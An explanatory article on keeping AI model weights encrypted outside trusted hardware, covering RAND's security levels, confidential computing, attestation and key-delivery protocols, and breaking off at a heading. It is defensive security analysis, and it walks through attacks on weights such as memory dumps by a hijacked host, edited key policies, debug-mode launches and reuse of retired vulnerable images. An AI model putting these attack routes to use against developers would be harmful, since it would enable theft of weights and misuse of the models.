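# Keeping AI model weights encrypted outside trusted hardware, including during inference

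## What are model weights, and why does running a model expose them?

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and they determine what it can do. Running the model on an input, called inference, means multiplying and adding these numbers, which cannot be done while they are under ordinary encryption. A developer can encrypt the weights on a disk or as they cross a network, but must decrypt them to run the model. Whoever controls the machine can then normally copy them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for AI developers. The top two call for the weights to appear in readable form (plaintext) only inside hardware that shuts out the machine's own operating system and administrators.

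### What the file holds, and what a thief can do with it

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products. For example, with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1.2, one such sum is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1.2) = −0.2. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the final layer's sums give useful output, and after that the weights stay fixed. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights and inputs.

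The size of the file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of 1.8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, which take up 3.6 gigabytes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 2 bytes each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes, but Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits, or half a byte, which lowers the estimate to about 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, according to the cloud company Lambda. Part of the excess comes from the 4-bit format, which adds a shared scaling factor for each small block of weights.

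RAND says this size helps defenders, since a copy of several terabytes is easier to notice or block than a small one. But a file the size of Kimi K3 fits on one solid-state drive and takes only about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

RAND considers it "eminently feasible" for a thief who has the file to abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". RAND says the thief would need only two other things, one of which is the model's architecture, meaning the order and layout of its calculations. Developers find the architecture hard to keep secret because its description is short and many engineers must know it. A thief may also be able to infer it from the weights. For example, each file in Safetensors, a common format for weights, opens with a header that lists the name and shape of every block of numbers.

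A thief also needs computing power for inference, which costs far less than training. RAND's 2024 figures, though prices have changed since, were a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments). At those prices, the money spent on training would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. As a more recent example of the equipment needed, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that Kimi K3 runs on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and starts with one command, though the model "can barely fit". Needing such a server would stop most amateurs but not a company or a state, and cloud providers rent out similar machines.

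Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid the owner's restrictions. Filters, usage logs and account bans are separate programs on the developer's own servers, and the thief simply does not run them. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but the thief can remove it with further training, as elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* when explaining why weights need protection. The owner also cannot take the weights back. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

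### From the disk to the answer

Suppose a developer rents a server from a cloud company, stores the weights on it as an encrypted file, and runs them with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. vLLM loads the weights before the first user's request arrives and keeps them loaded for all the requests that follow.

The file on disk is encrypted and useless without the key. To load the model, the server fetches the key and decrypts the file into main memory, the working memory of its ordinary processor. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) built an encrypted file format like this in *CryptoTensors*. Their software decrypts each block of weights the first time a program requests it, then keeps the plaintext in memory to avoid decrypting it again. With one common programming library, loading a block of about 300 megabytes raised memory use to nearly 900 megabytes, because the loader held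 the encrypted version, the decrypted version and another copy for the program that requested it. Zhu and colleagues designed the format to stop someone who has the file but lacks the key, but someone who can read the server's memory can take the decrypted weights without the file or the key.

Encrypting the whole disk instead of the file doesn't protect the weights any better. The operating system decrypts the data as it reads it and keeps recently used files unencrypted in a cache in main memory. When Kabakibo and colleagues timed how fast vLLM loads models, the files were already in that cache, so vLLM was in effect reading them from main memory.

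Next, the server copies the weights to the accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, usually a GPU. Inference programs may send them directly from the file's pages in memory or through temporary staging buffers, which add another copy; *UMLoad* (2026) describes both routes. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that on most servers the weights cross the link between processor and accelerator unencrypted.

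The weights stay in the accelerator's memory for as long as the service runs, which may be millions of requests. The chip reads them on every pass and never changes them. For speed, inference software also stores them in large unbroken blocks, in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues argue that this layout helps a thief, because a raw copy of the memory is enough to work out where each layer begins, its shape and its values. A large model is also spread over many chips. Lambda's installation of Kimi K3 uses sixteen GPUs in two servers, and each GPU holds part of the plaintext weights.

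A user's question arrives only at this point, over an encrypted connection. The server decrypts it, splits it into tokens and sends them to the accelerators. The accelerators run the tokens through the layers to produce one new token, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The server then encrypts the answer and sends it back. The answer does not include the weights, but the accelerators have read them in plaintext at every step.

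| Where the weights are | Form | Who can read them there |
|---|---|---|
| File on disk | Ciphertext | Only someone who also gets the key |
| Main memory, with its caches and staging buffers | Plaintext | The operating system, the hypervisor, administrators of either, someone with equipment at the machine |
| Link from processor to accelerator | Plaintext | Someone who attaches a recording device to the link |
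| Accelerator memory | Plaintext | Software in control of the accelerator, including the host's; someone who probes the hardware |

The people and programs in the right-hand column differ in how easily they can read the weights. An operating system manages the memory of every program on the machine and can write a running program's memory to a file, as is routine in debugging. A hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one physical server, can save a virtual machine's entire memory in order to pause the machine or move it elsewhere. Both can read the weights without breaking any protection. A cloud administrator with full ("root") privileges can do the same, which is why *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists rogue administrators among the threats to weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) adds other customers of the same cloud,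 but such a customer would first need a flaw or a careless setting in the isolation between virtual machines. Someone with physical access to the server needs tools and time to extract the weights.

An outside hacker who takes over an administrator's account can read whatever that administrator can. If a developer buys its own servers, the cloud company can no longer read the weights, but the developer's own administrators still can, and so can anyone who steals their passwords.

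### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit on a network, and in use while a processor works on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, says in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that encryption is now common for the first two states, while protecting data in use is "the new frontier". Microsoft, for example, already encrypts data at rest and in transit on its Azure cloud.

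Encryption at rest protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or finds a forgotten backup, provided the key is stored elsewhere. Encryption in transit protects them from someone who taps the cable between two data centres. Neither protects the weights once the server has decrypted them to load the model. An intruder who controls the host can then copy the plaintext weights from memory, and can often take the decryption key too, because on an ordinary server the key passes through the same memory.

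Attackers have long stolen other kinds of data from working memory, as malicious software did in the breach of the American retailer Target. In a companion paper, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) cites that breach as a sign that attackers turn to data in use once storage and networks become harder targets.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on weights while they stay encrypted, at least in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The remaining option is to decrypt the weights where the host cannot read them.

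### Hardware that keeps the host out

The general name for this option is confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as "the protection of data in use" by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

A **trusted execution environment**, or TEE, is a region of a processor where, under the Consortium's definition, outsiders cannot view the data, change it, or change the code that works on it. Outsiders include the operating system, the hypervisor, the system's administrators and the owner of the building. If an administrator of an ordinary server orders the operating system to dump the memory of a running inference program, the dump contains the weights. If the program runs in a TEE, the administrator gets ciphertext or an error. The barrier has to be in hardware because software cannot protect itself from the layers beneath it, and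 someone who controls the operating system can bypass the rules it enforces.

A **confidential virtual machine** is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A developer can rent one from Google or Microsoft and install an operating system and vLLM on it much as on any other rented machine. The cloud's hypervisor still starts it, gives it processor time and can shut it down, but cannot read its memory. However, anyone who can log in to the virtual machine with full privileges can still see what an administrator normally sees. The protection also covers only the ordinary processor, while the weights are on the accelerator when the model runs, so the accelerator needs its own protection.

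**Attestation** lets someone check what software a remote computer is running before trusting it. The developer's computer sends the server a random number. The server's trusted hardware computes a short fingerprint of the loaded software, which changes if the software changes at all. It signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The developer's computer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software, and confirms that the reply includes its random number, which shows that the reply is new. If an administrator has added one line to the inference program to save the weights to disk, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. If the approved program already contained a flaw that leaks weights, the check still passes, because attestation only identifies the software that is running.

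A **key management service** (KMS) stores decryption keys and controls who may use them. An ordinary KMS might release the key for the weights to any server that logs in with the right account, including one that an intruder has taken over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter policy, under which the service permits decryption only for requests from inside a TEE and uses attestation to confirm where they come from. A hijacked server can still send the right account name and password, but it has no valid attestation, so the service refuses the request and the weights file on the server's disk stays encrypted.

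## Why do the higher security levels forbid plaintext weights outside trusted hardware?

RAND asks for trusted hardware only from SL4 upwards, where the expected attackers are states. At lower levels, it relies on ordinary servers with good software, careful procedures and access to the weights limited to a few people. RAND adds the hardware requirement at SL4 because it assumes that a developer facing a capable state will eventually lose control of a server, and the weights have to stay safe even when that happens.

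### How RAND graded attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were national security officials, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre with soldiers. It included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of undisclosed cases.

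RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their "operational capacity" and defined a security level to match each one.

| Attacker class | Roughly equal to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or a disloyal employee | SL3 |
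| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public's, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

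The experts then scored how likely each class is to succeed with each attack against an average technology company. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and 5 means more than 80%. The scores are a rough midpoint of expert opinion, since nobody has counted how often such attacks succeed. They determine the security level at which each defence starts. For example, getting an agent hired by the developer scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so defences against it start at SL4.

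RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as "likely" able to stop the attackers each level is meant for. It says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to stop most of the attackers at its level.

### What each level adds

At SL1, the developer encrypts the weights on a best-effort basis. At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops. The developer encrypts them in storage and keeps the keys in a key management service. Plaintext weights may not cross public or unencrypted connections. These rules still leave the weights readable in the server's memory, and RAND does not expect SL2 to stop insiders.

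SL3 aims to stop insiders, so even authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly. They work through restricted interfaces, which let them run the model or do approved research but make it hard to copy the weights. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and RAND would give only 20 people the ability to do it. The weights also move to machines kept free of less secure software. But the operating system on those machines can still read everything in memory.

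At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights go into a physically separate installation, where special-purpose hardware handles every outside connection and limits how much data can leave. RAND adds confidential computing "when available" to protect the weights during use. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that only one GPU, Nvidia's H100, supported the technology, and that the technology was not yet ready for wide use.

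SL5 keeps all of these measures and adds more. RAND expects training, and research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on a network with no outside connection. For serving users, it proposes a new version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that lets banks and certificate authorities store and use secret keys without revealing them. The new version would hold the weights, run or fine-tune the model on request, and have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

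SL5 also requires irrecoverable keys, a deliberate tradeoff that means a developer who loses the key to a copy of the weights also loses that copy. RAND's interviewees said that even well-defended organisations often give a few people, for example in the legal department, emergency access to all the encryption keys. An attacker who takes over one of those accounts bypasses most of the other defences.

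RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip suppliers and national security officials, who are drawing up a technical plan for closing that gap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

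### The three conditions at SL4

RAND presents confidential computing as a measure to adopt, not as a ban on plaintext elsewhere. The ban follows from three conditions that it attaches:

1. The TEE protects against physical attacks.
2. The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key exists only inside the TEE.
3. The TEE runs only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response. It cannot output the weights, the key or anything else that does not come directly from the model.

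Without physical protection, a technician with the right equipment could read data that the operating system cannot. RAND noted that GPUs in 2024 lacked this protection, so no developer could have used them to meet all three conditions.

The rule about the key stops a thief from bypassing the TEE. If a copy of the key exists outside the TEE, a thief can steal both the key and the encrypted file, then decrypt the weights on another machine. RAND's wording is stricter than the common practice of having an outside key management service send the key to any server that passes attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 in effect require the key service to run inside the TEE.

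The rule about code is needed because a TEE protects whatever program it runs. If an attacker could load their own program and obtain the key, the TEE would decrypt the weights for that program too. The audit requirement may be the hardest to meet. RAND expects popular machine-learning software would fail a strict review because it depends on so much other code. A developer would have to work hard to secure that software or write its own.

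### The argument from a compromised server

RAND's reasons are spread over several chapters. Put together, they make this argument:

1. The strongest attackers know of software flaws that defenders do not.
2. Over the life of a model, such an attacker will therefore probably gain control of at least one machine that runs it.
3. Whoever controls an ordinary server can read the weights in its memory.
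4. One stolen copy is enough, and the owner can never take it back.
5. Therefore, a machine under an attacker's control must contain only encrypted weights, apart from a region that its own operating system and administrators cannot read.

There is good evidence that attackers hold unknown flaws, called zero-days because the maker has had no days to fix them. A 2017 RAND study found that a typical zero-day stays secret for about five years after an attacker finds it. Google has recorded an average of about 30 a year in real attacks since 2014, and it can count only those that somebody noticed. Zero-days sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million, so even an OC3 group could afford some. States can also get them in other ways. China, for example, requires researchers to report flaws to the government before telling the company whose product is affected.

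A defender can survive an attacker with two zero-days by adding a second barrier and monitoring software. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 can break through the barriers and disable the monitoring as well.

Past attacks support the prediction that some server will be breached. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers believed to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The hackers then attacked more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. AI systems may be easier targets than most. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that GPU firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, usually goes unaudited. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read data that another had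 left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights.

An attacker can also gain control through a person. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Nevo argues that how much value stolen weights keep after a better model appears depends on what the thief wants. A country trying to catch up economically gains less from an old model, though it might still save years. A model that can help someone carry out a terrible attack can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

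An attacker will probably be able to read the weights on an ordinary server, but must also get them out of the building. A developer could therefore leave the weights unencrypted on the server and concentrate on stopping large transfers. RAND also wants isolation and limits on output, but does not rely on them alone. One of its experts said that classified networks meant to have no link to the internet still made unintended connections about 300 times a year. Keeping the weights encrypted protects them when such a barrier fails.

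The conclusion also depends on people being able to use a model without anyone reading its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to research methods and design knowledge, which exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer cannot lock these other secrets inside a chip in the same way, because an engineer has to read and understand a training method to use it.

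### One server under three sets of measures

Suppose a state agency has no physical access to a server running a model, but takes full control of it through an unknown flaw in the hypervisor. What the agency can steal depends on which measures the developer has adopted.

Under SL2 measures, the server has already decrypted the weights to answer users' requests, so the agency can get them by copying the server's memory. If the key is also in memory, the agency can decrypt any other copy encrypted with that key.

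Under SL3 measures, the developer's staff can use the weights only through a restricted interface. The agency controls the system underneath that interface, so it can read the weights directly from memory. Its risk of discovery is greater, since SL3 calls for automatic alerts when traffic looks unusual. If the agency can avoid or disable those alerts, it gets the same plaintext weights as before.

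Under SL4 measures, a copy of the server's memory contains the weights only in encrypted form. The agency might change the inference program so that it writes the weights to disk, but the TEE runs only code that the developer has signed. The agency can still shut the server down. It may also be able to send the model its own questions while it controls the machine, since confidential computing does not prevent misuse of a model where it runs.

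| Measures in place | What the agency can read | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Plaintext weights in memory, perhaps the key | The full model |
| SL3 | Plaintext weights in memory, perhaps the key | The full model, if it avoids detection during the transfer |
| SL4 | Encrypted weights | Ciphertext and any answers it gets from the model |

The ciphertext still has some value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can store it for years, hoping to steal the key later or to benefit from a breakthrough in code-breaking.

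### Whom the developer must trust instead

The example assumes the TEE works. With confidential computing, a developer no longer has to trust the server's operating system, hypervisor or administrators, but has to trust others more.

The chip maker designs the barrier around the TEE, and each attestation relies on its keys. A design flaw could let the host read protected memory. An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge an attestation and make an ordinary server look like a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider sabotage at the supplier, where someone plants a flaw in the hardware before it reaches the data centre.

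The secrecy of the weights also depends on the developer's key service. If that service is outside the TEE, anyone who can change its rules can make it release the key to a different machine. An attacker might do this with one stolen administrator account, without accessing the server that runs the model.

The developer has to trust the code inside the TEE because that code handles the plaintext weights. A bug in how it reads a user's request could let an attacker take it over from outside. An attacker could also tamper with the computers that build the code, so that the developer signs a version that leaks the weights.

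This is still worthwhile if the new list is shorter and easier to check than the old one. An operating system and hypervisor contain a lot of code unrelated to inference, and administrators can change both. A small program that only loads and runs a model gives an attacker far fewer places to look for flaws. The advantage shrinks, however, if the developer puts a whole virtual machine in the TEE, because the TEE then contains a complete operating system.

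If a powerful state knows of undisclosed flaws in operating systems, as RAND assumes, it may also know of some in TEEs. The Confidential Computing Consortium, quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims only to make reading a TEE's contents no longer "economically or logically viable". An attack that is uneconomic for a criminal might be worthwhile for a state with a $1 billion budget, especially if it has already developed the tools for other operations.

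RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. The TEE can therefore never be the only layer protecting the weights.

RAND wants more layers against stronger attackers because each layer lowers the chance that an attacker gets through all of them. If an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking any one layer, the chance of breaking two is 9%, four about 0.8%, and eight less than 0.01%. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, which is hard to achieve. If the same administrator manages three layers, or the same chip enforces them, one success may defeat all three.

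### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

Each of these views would undermine the case for trusted hardware. If SL3 is enough, developers can keep attackers out of their servers, or at least stop them from stealing the weights, so SL4 adds cost for little benefit. If nothing can stop OC5 operations, neither can a TEE, though a TEE might still stop the much more common OC4 operations.

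Public evidence cannot settle this disagreement, because there is least of it about the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This gives some reason to doubt the optimists, since a count of publicly known attacks would understate states' abilities. It also means outsiders cannot check RAND's estimates for OC5.

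The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow down research or change how a company works. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also disagreed about whether limits on output would work without hindering legitimate use.

RAND found overwhelming agreement on only two points, the need for confidential computing and the need for sound basic security, such as systems that let a security team see and control what happens on its network. Nevo called the support for confidential computing a "shocking consensus". He expected it to add little burden once the hardware was ready, whereas many other SL4 measures would make daily work harder, which may partly explain its appeal.

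*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the American standards agency NIST, calls confidential computing a "critical advancement" for sensitive work in the cloud. One of its three authors works for Intel, which sells the technology.

The experts agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but Nevo warned against treating it as a "silver bullet" and doubted that it would suffice against some attackers. The threats Nevo listed were misuse of the model where it runs, sophisticated physical attacks, tampering in the hardware supply chain, leaks through side effects such as power use, and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. The developer must also trust the people who decide which code to sign.

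## How does the key reach the trusted hardware and nobody else?

A TEE contains no weights when it starts. They arrive as ciphertext, and the key that decrypts them has to travel over a network that the host controls. RAND set conditions for that key but did not describe a way to deliver it. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic worked one out in a 2025 paper, which Irregular presents as going beyond RAND's "brief directions". They assume that the attacker already controls every machine and network link in the system, including the server that contains the TEE, but cannot reach inside the TEE itself.

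### The delivery, step by step

The design uses envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts or "wraps" the data key. The KMS therefore only has to process a key of a few dozen bytes, not a weights file of a terabyte or more.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with the data key. This happens on the developer's own machines, so the host sees nothing yet. The danger at this point is leftovers. Unless training also takes place in a TEE, a plaintext copy exists somewhere, and for models at SL4 or SL5 Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying it once the encrypted copy is ready.

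2. The KMS wraps the data key. The developer keeps only the wrapped version.

3. The developer puts the encrypted weights and the wrapped key in ordinary cloud storage. An attacker can copy both, but gets only ciphertext. The attacker can also alter the file. If the developer used a cipher mode such as AES-GCM, which adds a tag that nobody can recompute without the key, decryption of the altered file simply fails.

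4. The host launches the image, which is the packaged software that will run in the TEE. The image is not secret. It contains no keys and no weights, and an attacker may read all of it. An attacker may also change it before launch, but that changes its fingerprint.

5. The program in the TEE creates a one-time pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE's memory, can open it. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains both the fingerprint and the public key. The program then opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends the document along with the wrapped data key. All of this passes through the host, because the TEE has no other route to the outside. The obvious attack is to swap in a different public key, so that the KMS encrypts its reply for the attacker. It fails because the hardware's signature covers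 the public key too.

6. The KMS checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved images. An attacker could send an old, genuine document that they recorded earlier. Even if the KMS accepted it, the reply would be useless to the attacker, who does not have the private key that matches the old public key.

7. The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back. The host can record this reply but cannot open it.

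8. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE. If the TEE is on the ordinary processor, the program must then encrypt the weights again for the trip to the accelerator. The host can still send the program malformed files and requests in the hope of triggering a bug.

An attacker can also refuse to forward any of these messages, which stops the service but reveals nothing.

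The protocol works only if the software at both ends performs its checks correctly. If the program in the TEE fails to verify the KMS's certificate, the host can pose as the KMS, intercept the exchange and supply its own key and file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this kind of interception "potentially devastating". If the KMS doesn't validate signatures properly, it could accept a malicious image as an approved one.

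Other companies have published much the same sequence. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* applies it to a confidential virtual machine. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a version in which the weights are sent as an encrypted container image, container images being the usual format for distributing cloud software. Both the model's owner and the user check the TEE before the key is sent.

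### Where should the key service run?

The most convenient KMS is the cloud company's own key service, under the developer's account. Some of these services can already check attestations, so the developer only has to write a policy that permits decryption by a TEE with an approved fingerprint. But an administrator can change that policy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who steals an administrator's login to the developer's Amazon cloud account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, and edits that key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. The cloud service then decrypts the weights at the attacker's request.

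A developer can reduce this risk by letting very few people edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the KMS offline until a server needs to load the weights. The KMS can stay offline between loads because a server needs the key only to load the model, not to answer each request. The developer may discover a theft from the logs only after the attacker has the weights. None of these measures protects against the cloud company, which has physical and network access to the machines that run its key service.

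Alternatively, the developer can run the KMS on its own machine, in its own building or with a different cloud company. An attacker with the stolen Amazon login can then copy the ciphertext but cannot get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option "eliminates the risk of policy edits", which seems too strong, because a disloyal administrator or someone who takes over the developer's machine can also change its rules. The developer also takes on work the cloud company would otherwise do, such as protecting the stored keys and validating attestation documents, where mistakes are easy to make. Requests for the key may also have to cross the internet.

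The remaining option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, as part of the same trusted software that runs the model. The software generates the key inside the TEE and never releases it. If the rules for using the key are part of the software image, nobody can edit them without changing its fingerprint.

Only this option meets RAND's SL4 condition that the key exist only inside the TEE, because the other two each leave a usable key on a machine outside it.

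Having the TEE keep its own key is also the hardest option to build. Some current TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage and no secret source of random numbers that would repeat after a restart, so the software can't save its key or recreate it. Encrypting the key and writing it to the host's disk doesn't help, because that takes a second key, which also has to be stored somewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention keeping the TEE running permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut would then destroy the key and make every copy of the weights encrypted with it unreadable.

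RAND accepts that kind of loss at SL5, but a company that has just paid for a frontier training run will want a backup. It could run several TEEs in different places and let each one pass the key to another that presents a valid attestation. This brings back a smaller version of the policy problem. When the developer fixes a bug, the new image has a new fingerprint, and the old TEEs need a rule for whether to accept it. If they accept any image the developer has signed, whoever controls the signing key can approve an image that leaks the weights. If they accept no new images, the developer can't update the software without starting again from another copy of the weights.

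### How does anyone know what the code does?

The KMS approves a program by its fingerprint, so somebody has to establish beforehand that the program doesn't leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that everyone with something at stake should be able to read the source code, either because the developer and the cloud company share it or because it is public.

The TEE runs the finished image, so auditing the source code is not enough. A compiler turns the source into a binary, a second tool packs the binary into a container, and a third either packs the container into an image for the TEE or signs the container's fingerprint. Someone who tampers with any of these stages can insert a leak that does not appear in the source.

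A build is reproducible if the same source always produces exactly the same bytes. A second team can then build the image independently and compare the results, and any difference needs an explanation. All three stages have to be reproducible. For a developer worried about its own insiders, the second build is useful only if it runs on machines that the first team's administrators cannot access.

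If a reproducible build isn't possible, specialists can compare the binary with the source using tools such as BinDiff. A developer can also use an image that an outside group has built and checked, but the developer then depends on how good those checks were.

Matching builds do not rule out a sabotaged compiler, since two teams that use the same bad compiler may get the same bad image. The build tools therefore need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk by Aumasson and Merino, who showed that build tools for Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of TEE, came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced them with altered versions. Malware can also infect a saved template of a build machine or the laptop of an engineer who writes the code.

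Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the image small by starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs. Attackers could still exploit any software that remains, including the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, the code that reads users' requests and the small programs that look up network addresses. A well-designed loader can run many models without being modified, so a developer would not have to repeat the audit for each new model.

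The minimum size of the image depends on where the inference software runs. NVIDIA puts all of that software, which it says could be vLLM, inside the image, on the principle that any component with access to plaintext weights belongs within the trusted boundary. vLLM is a large program that a developer would want to update often.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a different division, in which most of the inference server stays outside the trusted virtual machine, where engineers can change it freely. Inside that machine, a small trusted loader decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, a restriction meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

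This leaves much less code to audit inside the boundary, but it makes the build server a very attractive target. An attacker who took it over could sign a program that copies the weights out, and the loader would accept it while the loader's own fingerprint stayed the same. In June 2025 Anthropic was still relying on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. The design at that stage would therefore not have met RAND's condition on physical attacks or kept out a hostile hypervisor. Anthropic called it "just a sketch" of early research.

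### Debug mode and retired images

An image that passes every audit can still leak the weights if the KMS approves it under the wrong circumstances, such as when it is running in debug mode. TEEs often have this mode so that programmers can pause the software and inspect its memory during development. An attacker who controls the host could launch the approved image in debug mode and read the weights as the program decrypts them. The attestation therefore has to show whether debug mode is on, and the KMS has to refuse the key if it is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if a debug-mode TEE can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably decrypt them outside a TEE as well, so trying to decrypt them in debug mode is a useful test of the KMS's rules.

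An old version left on the approved list can also expose the key or the weights. Suppose version 1 of an image has a bug that lets a malformed request take over the program. The developer releases version 2 but forgets to remove version 1's fingerprint from the list. An attacker who controls a host needs only a copy of version 1, which may not be hard to find since images aren't secret. The attacker launches it on genuine hardware, and the KMS receives a genuine attestation for an approved image and releases the key. The attacker then uses the bug to read the key or the weights from inside.

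Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another word for a TEE). The remedy is to withdraw an image's access to the key as soon as the developer retires the image. This takes some care when there are thousands of servers to update. If the developer withdraws version 1's access too early, servers still using it cannot reload the model after a restart, but every day of delay leaves the bug open to attack.

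### How long does stolen ciphertext stay safe?

Stealing ciphertext in the hope of decrypting it years later is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

A thief who has stolen a copy of the encrypted weights could later break into the key management service (KMS) and take the key. A developer can guard against this by re-encrypting the weights under new keys and destroying the old ones, so the KMS no longer holds a key that decrypts the stolen copy. Using different keys for different copies also limits how much one stolen key exposes.

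A thief without the key has to wait for a breakthrough in code-breaking, which is much more likely for one of the design's two kinds of cryptography than for the other. The weights are encrypted with a symmetric cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Delivering the key and signing attestations depend on public-key cryptography, in which one key is public and its partner is secret.

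#### The cipher on the weights

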